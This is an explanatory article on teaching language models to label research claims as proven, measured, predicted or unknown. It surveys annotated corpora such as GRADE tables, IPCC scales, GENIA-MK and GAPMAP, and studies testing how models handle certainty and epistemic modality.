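# Training language models to mark whether a claim is proven, measured, predicted or unknown

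## What does it mean to label a claim proven, measured, predicted or unknown?

A status label marks what kind of support a claim has. The labels proven, measured, predicted and unknown cover most claims in research literature. They matter for language models because people now ask chat assistants, and systems that search many documents and write long cited reports, to summarise research they will not read themselves. Researchers have studied parts of the labelling task, such as how models treat cautious wording or grade medical evidence, much more than the whole task.

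Here is an invented passage about city traffic. The theorem in it is real; the trial, the transport office and the forecast are not.

> If the delay on every road increases linearly with its traffic, and every driver takes the quickest route, total travel time is at most four-thirds of the lowest possible. In a six-week trial in one city, 412 drivers who received coordinated route advice spent 7% less time driving than a comparison group. In March 2026 the city's transport office forecast that congestion would fall by a fifth by 2035 if most drivers used the service. No one has studied whether the savings last once drivers learn which advice they can ignore.

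A careless summary might run:

> Drivers who choose their own routes spend at most a third more time driving than necessary. Coordinated advice cuts driving time by 7% and will reduce congestion by a fifth by 2035. The savings last as drivers get used to the service.

The figures are all correct, but the theorem is missing its assumption about delay, and the loss can be far larger on roads where delay rises more steeply with traffic. The finding about 412 drivers is now about drivers in general, the forecast is missing its author and the condition it depends on, and a question that nobody had studied now has an answer. These are all examples of overclaiming, which means stating a claim more strongly, more broadly or with a higher status than its support allows.

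### What each label has to carry

A label alone would solve only part of the problem. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) proposes storing knowledge as separate claims, each with its conditions, origin, category of evidence and status. The information a reader needs most depends on the label.

*Proven* means derived from stated assumptions by a valid proof, so the label has to include the assumptions. For example, the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread, went unproved until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the three axioms on which the result depends, all standard in Lean.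 Because a valid proof could still be of the wrong statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also certified that the theorem in the code is the Riemann Hypothesis, after two independent tools had compared the statements. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, posted a 265-page guide for human readers that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright. The result can be labelled "proven" on the basis of the Lean code, but only "proven if these thirteen hypotheses hold" on the basis of the guide alone.

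*Measured* means observed in a particular sample, experiment or dataset, and the label has to include the sample and the method. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used one language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly articles state their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of eight journals, the model rated the claim in the discussion as the weakest. This doesn't show that abstracts overstate findings in general, because the journals all came from one publisher and no human rated the articles. As Thelwall notes, findings outside pure mathematics and symbolic logic are rarely beyond doubt, so most scientific findings will never qualify for a higher label than *measured*.

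A claim is *predicted* if it comes from a person, a model or a theory and is about something not yet observed. The label needs an author, a date and a time horizon. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, Lance Fortnow discussed several unproved assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. Fortnow wrote that researchers were unlikely to disprove them "in the near future". One of them was disproved in October 2026. Because "near" doesn't specify a date, we can't tell whether the forecast was right, as it would be with a horizon of 2020, or wrong, as it would be with a horizon of 2030.

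*Unknown* marks a question to which the research field has no adequate answer. To be more informative, the label should also record who has studied the question and what is missing. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) provides these details for one such question. The extended hypothesis makes Riemann's claim for every "number field", a number system built by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The company Axiom Math (2026) proved it for the totally real fields and one related class in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, but it remains open for number fields in general.

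Two recent papers define this label differently. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), on spatial reasoning in models that take images and text, calls a claim unknown when one can derive neither the claim nor its negation from the admitted facts. It also requires the record to name the decisive evidence that is missing. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reserves its "uncertain" verdict for claims on which relevant evidence exists but does not settle them. The traffic question would count as unknown under the first definition but not as uncertain under the second, since nobody has studied it. A label should show readers whether the evidence is divided or absent.

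A claim can be settled even when a model has no basis for judging it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) classes a statement as neither true nor false for a model when the model's internal knowledge gives too little probability to the statement and too little to its negation. This classification describes the model rather than the state of research. A model whose training data ended in mid-2026 could lack any support for a result that mathematicians have since proved, and "unknown" would then be the wrong label.

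### Kind, strength, wording, confidence and truth

A status label records the *kind* of support a claim has. Four other properties of the claim can vary even when the kind of support stays the same. *Evidence strength* is how well the available evidence supports the claim. *Expressed certainty* is how sure the text sounds. The *model's own confidence* is the probability a language model assigns to the claim, and *truth* is whether the claim is correct.

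Claims of the same kind can differ in strength, since a trial of 12 patients and a trial of 12,000 both measure something. Wording can also change while the kind stays the same. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a sentence saying that experiments give evidence to suggest that X may cause Y with one saying that the experimenters conclude that X causes Y. Both report experiments. Wording can vary even when the evidence is equally strong, as in the articles that Thelwall examined, where the abstract and discussion rest on the same data but are worded with different force.

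Truth is the property that people most often wrongly infer from the others. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes a passage from 1859 in which Riemann called the hypothesis "very probable" and wished for a rigorous proof. The hypothesis was true throughout the 167 years when nobody could have labelled it proven.

A well-supported claim can also be false. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the standard problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. For decades nobody found a faster algorithm, which supported ETH, and researchers built a body of theory on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published proofs that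 ETH is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Confident wording is no better a guide to truth. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent of matrix multiplication equals 2. This exponent measures how fast the work grows with the size of the tables of numbers. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it equals 9/4.

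A builder of such systems might easily mistake the model's confidence in a claim for the claim's truth, its kind of support or the strength of its evidence. A model trained before October 2026 would have had good reason to give ETH a high probability, but that confidence would not have matched the truth. Confidence also cannot change the kind of support a claim has. *PAGR* (2026), a design for systems that answer from retrieved documents, sorts statements into base facts, derived facts and hypotheses, and its rules do not allow a numerical score or a language model's assertion to promote a hypothesis. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a specification for recording how a model reached its output, measures the gap between confidence and evidence strength as declared confidence minus the confidence that the recorded grounds support.

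A model's confidence in a claim can be almost unrelated to how certain its wording sounds. Belem and colleagues tested this for models that rewrite scientific findings. They asked each model how strongly it believed a claim and compared the answer with whether its rewrite had made the claim sound more or less certain. The correlation was about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A claim can be correct and still unsupported. *Knowledization* (2026) notes that in systems that consult stored sources, a document may be available and the model may be confident even though the document does not support the particular claim.

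### Hard cases

Some claims do not fit neatly under one label, such as a theorem that depends on an unproved hypothesis. Researchers proved, for instance, that if ETH is true, then finding the largest fully connected group in a network takes exponential time. The proof establishes the whole "if … then" sentence but not its second half. After ETH was refuted, such theorems remained valid but were no longer evidence of difficulty. Hundreds of theorems that assumed the Riemann Hypothesis can now drop the condition, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page. Relying on a published theorem is less of a concern than assuming a conjecture. Axiom Math used three results from the literature without reproving them, so the computer check covers only the deduction from those three. The label "proven" still fits, but it should include what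 the check covered.

A simulation result needs two labels. Suppose engineers simulate the traffic service and find a 9% saving. They have measured what the program does under certain settings, but they are predicting that the city would see the same saving, and that prediction depends on every assumption in the program.

A pooled estimate combines the results of many trials into one number. It counts as measured even if no single trial produced that number, with the set of trials as its sample. The label should therefore include the analysts' rule for choosing trials and indicate how much the trials disagreed. How much to trust the number is a separate question, and medicine and climate science have their own schemes for grading the strength of evidence.

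A claim that extends measured data beyond the range measured is a prediction, however much data supports it. For example, the logarithmic integral is a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Up to 10¹⁹, the estimate has never fallen below the true count. The claim that it never does for larger numbers would be a prediction, and plusbeauxjours cites a proof that the order reverses near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

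Some sentences mix two kinds of claim. Alpöge's announcement, as Cook quotes it, claims a proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis and then adds a forecast with no date: "and I expect, with more time, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis too". The remedy is to split the sentence into atomic claims, statements small enough to check on their own, and label each. Alpöge also began the claim of a proof with "I believe". Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out that phrase on the day and added that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted one. The Lean communities certified the proof a day later, so a label needs its own date.

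Many sentences should get no label. A definition fixes what a word means, so no proof or experiment bears on it. Value judgements, such as "Cities ought to put buses before cars", should also go unlabelled. Opinions are harder to handle because they often appear alongside evidence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives reasons for believing that P ≠ NP, roughly that some puzzles are harder to solve than their solutions are to check. The post lists the failure of many attempts, which it notes is not mathematical evidence, then a theorem about what would follow if the belief were wrong, and finally "just my opinion". A summariser that merged the three would lose the distinctions that make the list useful.

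Taste can also influence a claim. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch recalls finding 2.37117 too ugly to be the true matrix multiplication exponent and 2.25 pretty enough. The guess that 2.25 might be optimal could be labeled "predicted" and attributed to Gasarch, but none of the four labels applies to his judgment that the number is pretty.

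### How models learn, and the terms for judging them

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that came next. This objective includes no separate label for whether a sentence is a theorem or a guess, so the model can learn that only from the text. *Fine-tuning on examples* continues the process on a smaller set of prompts paired with the answers developers want, which could include passages with correctly labeled claims.

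In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on people's preferences, or from an automatic test such as a proof checker. Belem and colleagues point to earlier work in which models tended to use emphatic wording after training on human preferences, though they do not treat this as the established cause of overstatement in rewriting.

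A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". Dropping one can turn a possibility into a stated fact. In an example from Belem and colleagues, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the report and named the disease as the cause.

That paraphrase fails on *faithfulness*, which is agreement between a summary and its source in content, status, strength and scope. A faithful summary can still be false, since a faithful summary of a mistaken paper repeats the mistake. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a 70% probability are true. Testing calibration takes many claims, and the result doesn't show whether any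 one of them is proven, measured, predicted or unknown. A well-calibrated model could have given the Riemann Hypothesis a 95% probability in 2025, even though it was unproven.

Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the output of another. Belem and colleagues used one to measure δ, the difference in certainty between a rewrite and its source, where a positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer. They showed gpt-5.4-mini both texts without saying which was the original, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale which sounded more certain. They then asked again with the order reversed, and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers picked different texts as more certain.

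A comparison with 129 human annotators on 240 pairs of texts tested whether the judge could stand in for people. The judge's rank correlation with the human consensus was 0.47, against 0.34 for the average individual annotator. Agreement among the annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So the judge approximates how certain a text sounds to a typical reader, but it was not asked to assess whether the evidence warrants that certainty.

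## Which labelled texts could teach the distinctions?

A language model can learn status labels from examples that people have already labelled. Experts in medicine and climate science routinely label claims, and researchers in language processing have built labelled collections of text, called *corpora*, for training and testing models. Most of the available labels describe the strength of the evidence or the certainty expressed, and few describe the kind of support a claim has.

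### Labels that experts already attach

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating medical evidence. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how reviewers use it at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. For each outcome, such as blood clots, the reviewers rate the strength of all the evidence together as high, moderate, low or very low "certainty". "Very low" means that the true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate, according to Cochrane's training slides, *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021).

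Reviewers start evidence from randomised trials at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, also starts trials without randomisation at high, but Cochrane starts all non-randomised studies at low unless reviewers use ROBINS-I, a tool for judging bias. Reviewers then look for five problems: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (for example, from a different population), imprecise estimates and unpublished studies. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, though never below very low. Three other considerations can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence.

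A sample table in the Cochrane chapter gives three different labels to the evidence from one review of one treatment, compression stockings for long flights. In nine studies with 2,637 participants, stockings cut the risk of symptomless clots in deep veins by about 90%, and the reviewers rated this evidence high. They rated the evidence on clots in surface veins moderate, because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small increase. They lowered the evidence on swelling two levels to low, because the studies had neither validated nor blinded the measurement.

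These tables are useful for training because they often pair a grade with a sentence. In another sample table from Schünemann and colleagues, the evidence that probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children on antibiotics is moderate for those under five and low for older ones. The matching comments are "Probably decreases the incidence of diarrhoea" and "May decrease the incidence of diarrhoea". A model could learn from such pairs to choose a hedge that fits the evidence, but not to assign the four status labels, because claims at every GRADE level are measured.

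The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules for both. One scale, *confidence*, is a judgement of how valid a finding is, on five levels from very low to very high. To set the level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and agreement point to higher confidence, but there is no formula for turning the two ratings into a level.

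*Likelihood* expresses a probability in words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors choose a scale based on what they know. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they assign a confidence level where they can. They use likelihood when they can estimate a probability and have high or very high confidence in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to include in the chapter a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence, which would help anyone checking a label later.

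A model trained on IPCC sentences could easily draw the wrong lessons. The likelihood ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may state a finding without a qualifier if the evidence is overwhelming, so a missing label can indicate strong evidence. The report's author teams also interpreted the relationship between the confidence and likelihood scales differently. Most importantly for status labels, likelihood applies to both observed trends and projected changes, so "very likely" could describe either a measured claim or a predicted one. The guidance does distinguish even odds from ignorance, since authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

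Researchers have already built datasets for language models from clinical evidence grades and from IPCC statements labelled with their confidence levels. The IPCC dataset is called ClimateX.

### Corpora that label statements

The task of labelling kinds of support is older than today's chat assistants. Thompson, Nawaz and colleagues (2011), in *Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation*, labelled 36,858 "events" in 1,000 biomedical abstracts to make the corpus GENIA-MK. An event is one biological process or relationship that a sentence describes, such as a protein activating a gene, and a sentence contains three or four of them on average. Each event has five labels:

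- knowledge type: investigation, observation, analysis, method, fact or other
- certainty, on three levels
- polarity: whether the text says that the event happens or that it does not
- manner: high, low or neutral intensity
- source: the current paper or an earlier one

One of their examples is "The results suggest that the narL gene product activates the nitrate reductase operon", which counts as an analysis with slight doubt. The same event would count as a fact if the sentence began "It is known that", and as an investigation if it began "We examined whether", which would leave open whether the activation happens.

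A biologist and a linguist each labelled 104 of the abstracts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.84 for knowledge type to 0.93 for polarity. One of their most common disagreements was over whether a statement was an observation or a fact, because authors can state either in the present tense without a word that signals which it is.

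GENIA-MK comes closest of these corpora to labelling measured claims directly, since an observation from the current paper is a measured claim. Its other labels fit the remaining categories less well. A "fact" in biology is established knowledge, which usually rests on many measurements rather than a proof. An "investigation" is a question studied in the paper, and the next sentence may answer it, so it need not be unknown to the field.

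Thompson and colleagues chose three levels of certainty because finer distinctions were hard to make. In *Data-driven classification of the certainty of scholarly assertions* (2020), Prieto, Deus and colleagues later tested how many levels readers could tell apart. They gave 45 statements from genetics and molecular biology to 375 biomedical researchers, in separate surveys that offered two, three or four levels, and concluded that three worked best. They also asked whether each statement rested on direct evidence, indirect evidence or reasoning, speculation, or a citation, which is close to asking for a status label.

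In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) studied whole findings rather than biological events. Annotators read about 2,200 findings from news stories and abstracts and rated how certain each one sounded on a six-point scale. They also marked certainty or doubt about six aspects: numbers, the extent of an effect, probability, conditions, the author's own framing, and suggestions for action. For example, a sentence saying that a vaccine has a 76% chance of working is certain about the number but uncertain about the outcome. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.67 for whole sentences and averaged 0.57 for the aspects.

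The number of hedges in a finding had a correlation of only 0.55 with its rated certainty. One sentence in the corpus, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", contains no hedge from the standard list but expresses strong doubt. Pei and Jurgens then trained an estimator to predict the ratings, using SciBERT, a language model for scientific text. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratings on the full test set and 0.57 on a random sample of findings. A simpler model that used only hedge words had a correlation of about zero. The estimator can score thousands of sentences with little effort, but it measures only how certain a sentence sounds.

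Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, released 975 sentences from 312 articles to test UnScientify, a system that finds uncertainty by matching patterns of words. Two annotators marked 434 of the sentences as uncertain and recorded whether the doubt came from the article's authors, an earlier study or both. They settled disagreements by discussion. For example, in "It is possible that corticosteroids prevent some acute gastrointestinal complications", the doubt is the authors' own. Recording whose doubt it is would help a summariser avoid attributing an earlier team's speculation to the paper it is summarising.

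The SciClaim dataset, described in *Extracting Fine-Grained Knowledge Graphs of Scientific Claims* (Magnusson and Friedman, 2021), has 12,738 labels on 901 sentences, mostly from papers in social science, biomedicine and COVID-19 research. The labels mark the variables in a claim, the relationship between them, the evidence ("our SEIR model", a type of epidemic model), the belief status ("predicted") and the limits of the claim ("for medical staff"). Annotators often chose slightly different phrase boundaries that didn't change the meaning, so Magnusson and Friedman considered exact agreement a poor measure and instead had the annotators reach consensus on 250 shared examples. The labels for evidence and limits could teach a model to find the details that a status label has to include, such as the population in a measured claim.

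### Findings and their retellings

A summariser also needs examples of how claims change when someone retells them. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) introduces SPICED, a dataset of 6,000 pairs of findings, each matching a sentence from a paper with one from a news story or a tweet. Annotators rated 3,600 pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same), and an automatic similarity test assigned scores to the other 2,400. In one pair, a paper reported that most men in an "adult-onset" group had begun antisocial behaviour in early childhood. The news version attributed this to a researcher and added that the group reported fewer crimes. The pair's average rating was 4.4.

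Annotator agreement on SPICED, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.52 to 0.57 depending on the field, even after Wright and colleagues removed the least reliable annotators' ratings and replaced some outliers. The larger problem for status labels is that they told annotators to ignore phrases such as "The scientists show", which often indicate what kind of support a claim has. SPICED can teach a model to find the source sentence for a claim, but it does not test whether the retelling kept the claim's status.

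*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) comes closer to labelling overclaiming. Its corpus contains 800 pairs, each a finding and a retelling of it, from medicine, psychology, biology and computer science. Annotators labelled both versions for causality, certainty and sensationalism, and checked whether the retelling had generalised the finding. A change in a label counts as misreporting. Examples would include a correlation retold as a cause, or a result about mice retold as a result about mammals. RIGOURATE, a newer collection, contains scores for how far a paper's claims go beyond its evidence.

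When Pei and Jurgens applied their certainty estimator to 6,586 findings that appeared in both an abstract and a news story, the news versions sounded slightly less certain on average. Someone therefore has to label each pair before the news version can be used as an example of overclaiming.

### Gaps, plans and forecasts

Several corpora from 2025 cover statements about what researchers do not know or have not yet done. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tested models on explicit and implicit knowledge gaps. A gap is explicit if authors state it, for example by writing that no randomised trial has tested a therapy. Readers have to infer an implicit gap. In one illustration, a compound improves a biomarker in mice, but the biomarker correlates poorly with outcomes in people, so the reader can infer that it is unknown whether the compound helps patients.

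For explicit gaps, one study used two existing datasets, one with 657 gap statements from 286 paragraphs of biodiversity assessments and the other with about 2,900 sentences from COVID-19 papers. For implicit gaps, the researchers' laboratory annotated 212 biomedical paragraphs by hand and ran a pilot on about two dozen full papers. For 18 of the papers, the people who wrote them reviewed the gaps that the model had inferred. This check is valuable because a gap in one paper may not be a gap in the field.

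GAPMAP's definition of an explicit gap is broader than "unknown". Salem and colleagues include some sentences with hedges such as "may lead to", which could equally mark a measured claim with weak evidence. Gap statements also go out of date. For example, many questions that COVID-19 researchers called open in 2020 now have answers. A model that learned "unknown" from these sentences would also need to learn to attach a date.

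The largest collection, from *NSF-Scify* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025), contains 2.8 million claims from about 400,000 summaries of research grants from the US National Science Foundation. Language models separated claims, which the summary's writer stated or assumed to be true, from proposals to investigate something. In a grant on topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity only on their surface, one claim was that current materials face challenges that limit their potential, and one proposal was to study how such materials change between phases. When Rao and colleagues asked a model to extract only claims, it often included plans as if they were facts. Asking for claims and proposals together reduced this error.

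A team can plan an experiment without forecasting its result, so a proposal is not a prediction. However, Rao and colleagues also sorted a sample of 810 claims into eight categories, which include experimental findings, observed phenomena, theoretical predictions and knowledge gaps. No other corpus here comes as close to the four status labels, but none of the categories is for proofs, even though the grants include mathematics. The sorting also looks unreliable, since one of three randomly chosen examples of a knowledge gap is "CU began the Guerrero GPS project in 1997", a historical fact.

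For forecasts, *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (Prashar, Shukla and Jatowt, 2025) provides 19,540 Wikipedia sentences about well-known people, places and organisations. A model labelled 9,540 of them as future-related, meaning that they describe events or states the writer expected after the time of writing. On a sample of 2,000 sentences, agreement between the model's labels and those of human annotators had a kappa of 0.76. The label covers plans as well as forecasts, so it would apply both to the traffic office's forecast of less congestion by 2035 and to an announcement that the office plans to move to a new building.

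Prashar and colleagues also hid dates and phrases such as "plans to" before training their classifiers, so that the classifiers would have to use the rest of the sentence. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a status label for a forecast needs the date and time horizon. The labels also do not record who made the forecast.

### How far the labels cover the four kinds of claim

The table shows how well these sources match the four status labels. "Well" means annotators directly marked something close to the label. "Partly" means the label overlaps with others or covers only some of what a reader needs.

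| Source of labels | Proven | Measured | Predicted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Missing | Well, for strength | Missing | Missing |
| IPCC scales | Missing | Partly: mixed with projections | Partly: mixed with observations | Partly: limited evidence, low agreement |
| GENIA-MK, by Thompson and colleagues | Missing | Well: observations | Partly: tentative analyses | Partly: questions under study |
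| Certainty ratings, by Pei and Jurgens | Missing | Partly: certainty of findings | Missing | Missing |
| SPICED, by Wright and colleagues | Missing | Partly: matched findings | Missing | Missing |
| SciClaim, by Magnusson and Friedman | Missing | Partly: evidence and limits | Partly: belief status | Missing |
| UnScientify corpus, by Ningrum and colleagues | Missing | Missing | Partly: mixed with other doubt | Partly: mixed with other doubt |
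| GAPMAP, by Salem and colleagues | Missing | Missing | Missing | Well, without dates |
| NSF-SciFy, by Rao and colleagues | Missing | Partly: findings in a small sample | Partly: hypotheses in a small sample | Partly: gaps in a small sample |
| Future-related sentences, by Prashar and colleagues | Missing | Missing | Partly: forecasts mixed with plans | Missing |

None of these sources covers all four labels, though one that does may exist. The most striking gap is in examples of proven claims. Formal Conjectures, a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, records which statements are open, but it does not contain ordinary prose in which theorems appear beside measurements and forecasts.

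Simply merging the corpora would not fill the gaps. If every measured example came from biology abstracts and every predicted example came from Wikipedia, a model could score well by recognising the type of document. It might then label a forecast in a biology abstract as measured.

### What a model might learn by mistake

Most of the older corpora are biomedical. At least six of the eight earlier studies that Prieto and colleagues compare used biomedical or clinical text. This matters because fields express doubt differently. Thompson and colleagues cite research showing that biologists rely less on words such as "may" and "could" when they hedge than academic writers generally do. Theorems are also rare in biomedical abstracts. The newer corpora cover more fields. In the UnScientify corpus, for example, 621 of the 975 sentences come from social science.

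Many labels depend heavily on particular words. In GENIA-MK, every analysis and every investigation has a cue such as "suggest" or "examined", compared with 7% of observations and 5% of facts. "May" makes up two-thirds of the cues for low certainty. In the UnScientify corpus, 880 of the 975 sentences came from a search for known cue words. The pattern-matching system classified 80.8% of that corpus's sentences correctly, slightly more than the 79.9% for the best fine-tuned model in the BERT family. Word patterns may do less well on sentences that weren't selected for their cue words.

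Relying on verbal cues is especially risky when an author overclaims. If the author writes "we demonstrate" about a weak result, an annotator who follows the wording will mark it as certain, and a model trained on that label would learn to repeat the exaggeration. Annotators therefore need to see the evidence for a claim as well as its wording.

Most annotators saw too little context. A single sentence often does not show whether a claim comes from the current experiment, an earlier paper or general knowledge. Thompson and colleagues found that, even with whole abstracts, choosing between observation and fact sometimes required other sentences or knowledge of biology. The problem would be worse in mathematics, where a sentence that states a theorem can look identical to one that states a conjecture.

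Models can label far more text than people can, but they add their own errors. Rao and colleagues found that only 2.6% of the claims in one sample from a fine-tuned model were wrong. However, some of the errors were the kind that a status-label corpus should prevent. For example, one grant summary said that the research would "probably" be in certain areas, but the model left out "probably", so training another model on that claim would teach it to overclaim.

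Agreement between annotators also varies widely. Prieto and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two annotators rated 100 statements for certainty on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating to 43% of the statements and differed by more than one point on 8%. So people may agree on the rough level of certainty without agreeing on the exact one. The annotators of GENIA-MK agreed much more often, after practising on 70 abstracts with regular feedback and a 66-page guide. Careful training evidently helps, but some of that agreement may come from learning the same list of cue words.

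### An illustration of a four-label scheme

The following scheme is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It combines the separate labels of GENIA-MK, the three certainty levels that Prieto and colleagues support, and the attention to evidence and limits in SciClaim. An annotator would have the whole paper and would take five steps:

1. Split the sentence into atomic claims.
2. Label each claim proven, measured, predicted or unknown, or give it no label if it is a definition or a value judgement.
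3. Record the details that the label has to carry, using the rest of the paper where necessary.
4. Rate the expressed certainty as low, medium or high, without changing the status label.
5. Mark the words that signal the status, or write "none".

Suppose that a paper from March 2026 contains these two invented sentences:

> Drivers who received route advice spent 7% less time driving, and we expect similar savings in other cities by 2030. If delay on every road increases linearly with traffic, drivers who each take the quickest route spend at most a third more total time than necessary, but no one has studied whether advice narrows that gap.

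The annotator would record four claims:

| Claim | Status | Details | Expressed certainty | Words that signal the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice cut driving time by 7% | Measured | 412 drivers in one city, six weeks, with a comparison group | High | None |
| Other cities will see similar savings | Predicted | Forecast by the paper's authors in March 2026, for 2030 | Medium | "we expect" |
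| Drivers spend at most a third more time than necessary | Proven | Delay is linear and every driver takes the quickest route; the annotator has found the proof | High | None |
| Whether advice narrows the gap | Unknown | No study as of March 2026; a comparison with the lowest possible total time is missing | Not rated | "no one has studied" |

The sample size in the first row comes from the paper's methods section. The label in the third row depends on the annotator finding a proof, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is a theorem. If the annotator found only a simulation, the same sentence would need a different label.

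The corpus builders could choose sentences at random and then add reworded copies to keep a model from relying on cues in the wording. "Advice may have cut driving time by 7% in the trial" sounds less certain than the original, but the claim is still measured. Two people would label every claim independently, and the builders would publish both sets of labels. They would report agreement separately for status, details and certainty, because a combined figure could hide high agreement on status or low agreement on certainty.

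## Can language models recognise what kind of support a claim has?

To label a claim correctly, a model has to recognise the support behind a claim it reads. Researchers have tested parts of this ability. In some tests, models identify the kind of support, such as whether the given facts settle a question or whether a sentence reports a fact or somebody's belief. In others, they rate the strength of evidence on scales like those used in medicine and climate science. The results range from chance to rough agreement with experts, probably in part because some models could see more of the evidence than others.

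### Conclusions that must hold and conclusions that may hold

*Epistemic modality* is the grammar of words such as "must", "might" and "probably", which show how far a speaker's evidence supports a statement. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested whether models choose the word that fits the evidence, using 150 short stories built from five templates. In one template, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. The toy *must* be in the blue box if the story rules out red and green, but *may* be there if the story rules out only red.

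These stories resemble very small cases of two of the status labels, "proven" and "unknown". In the "must" version, the conclusion follows from the stated facts, as in a proof. In the "may" version, the facts support neither the claim nor its negation, which is one definition of "unknown".

Li and colleagues tested eight models from the Llama and Qwen families, four with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four with 70 to 72 billion. The small models chose correctly 51–72% of the time and the large ones 80–95%. A model that always answered "must" would be right half the time, so the researchers also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right. Qwen2-7B was right on 51.2% of single stories but only 2.4% of pairs, which means it gave the same answer to both versions almost every time. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, got 90.7% of pairs right.

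All four model families did better on "must" stories than on "may" stories, so their typical error was to express certainty when the facts left the question open. Adults scored 97–100% on similar stories in an earlier study, although Li and colleagues did not test people themselves.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested newer models on a related skill. The study gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who will probably come to a party is certain to come. Many models favoured "yes" or "no" whatever the question, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for questions where the correct answer was "yes" and those where it was "no", and used the lower figure as the score. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. Only nine models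 scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675.

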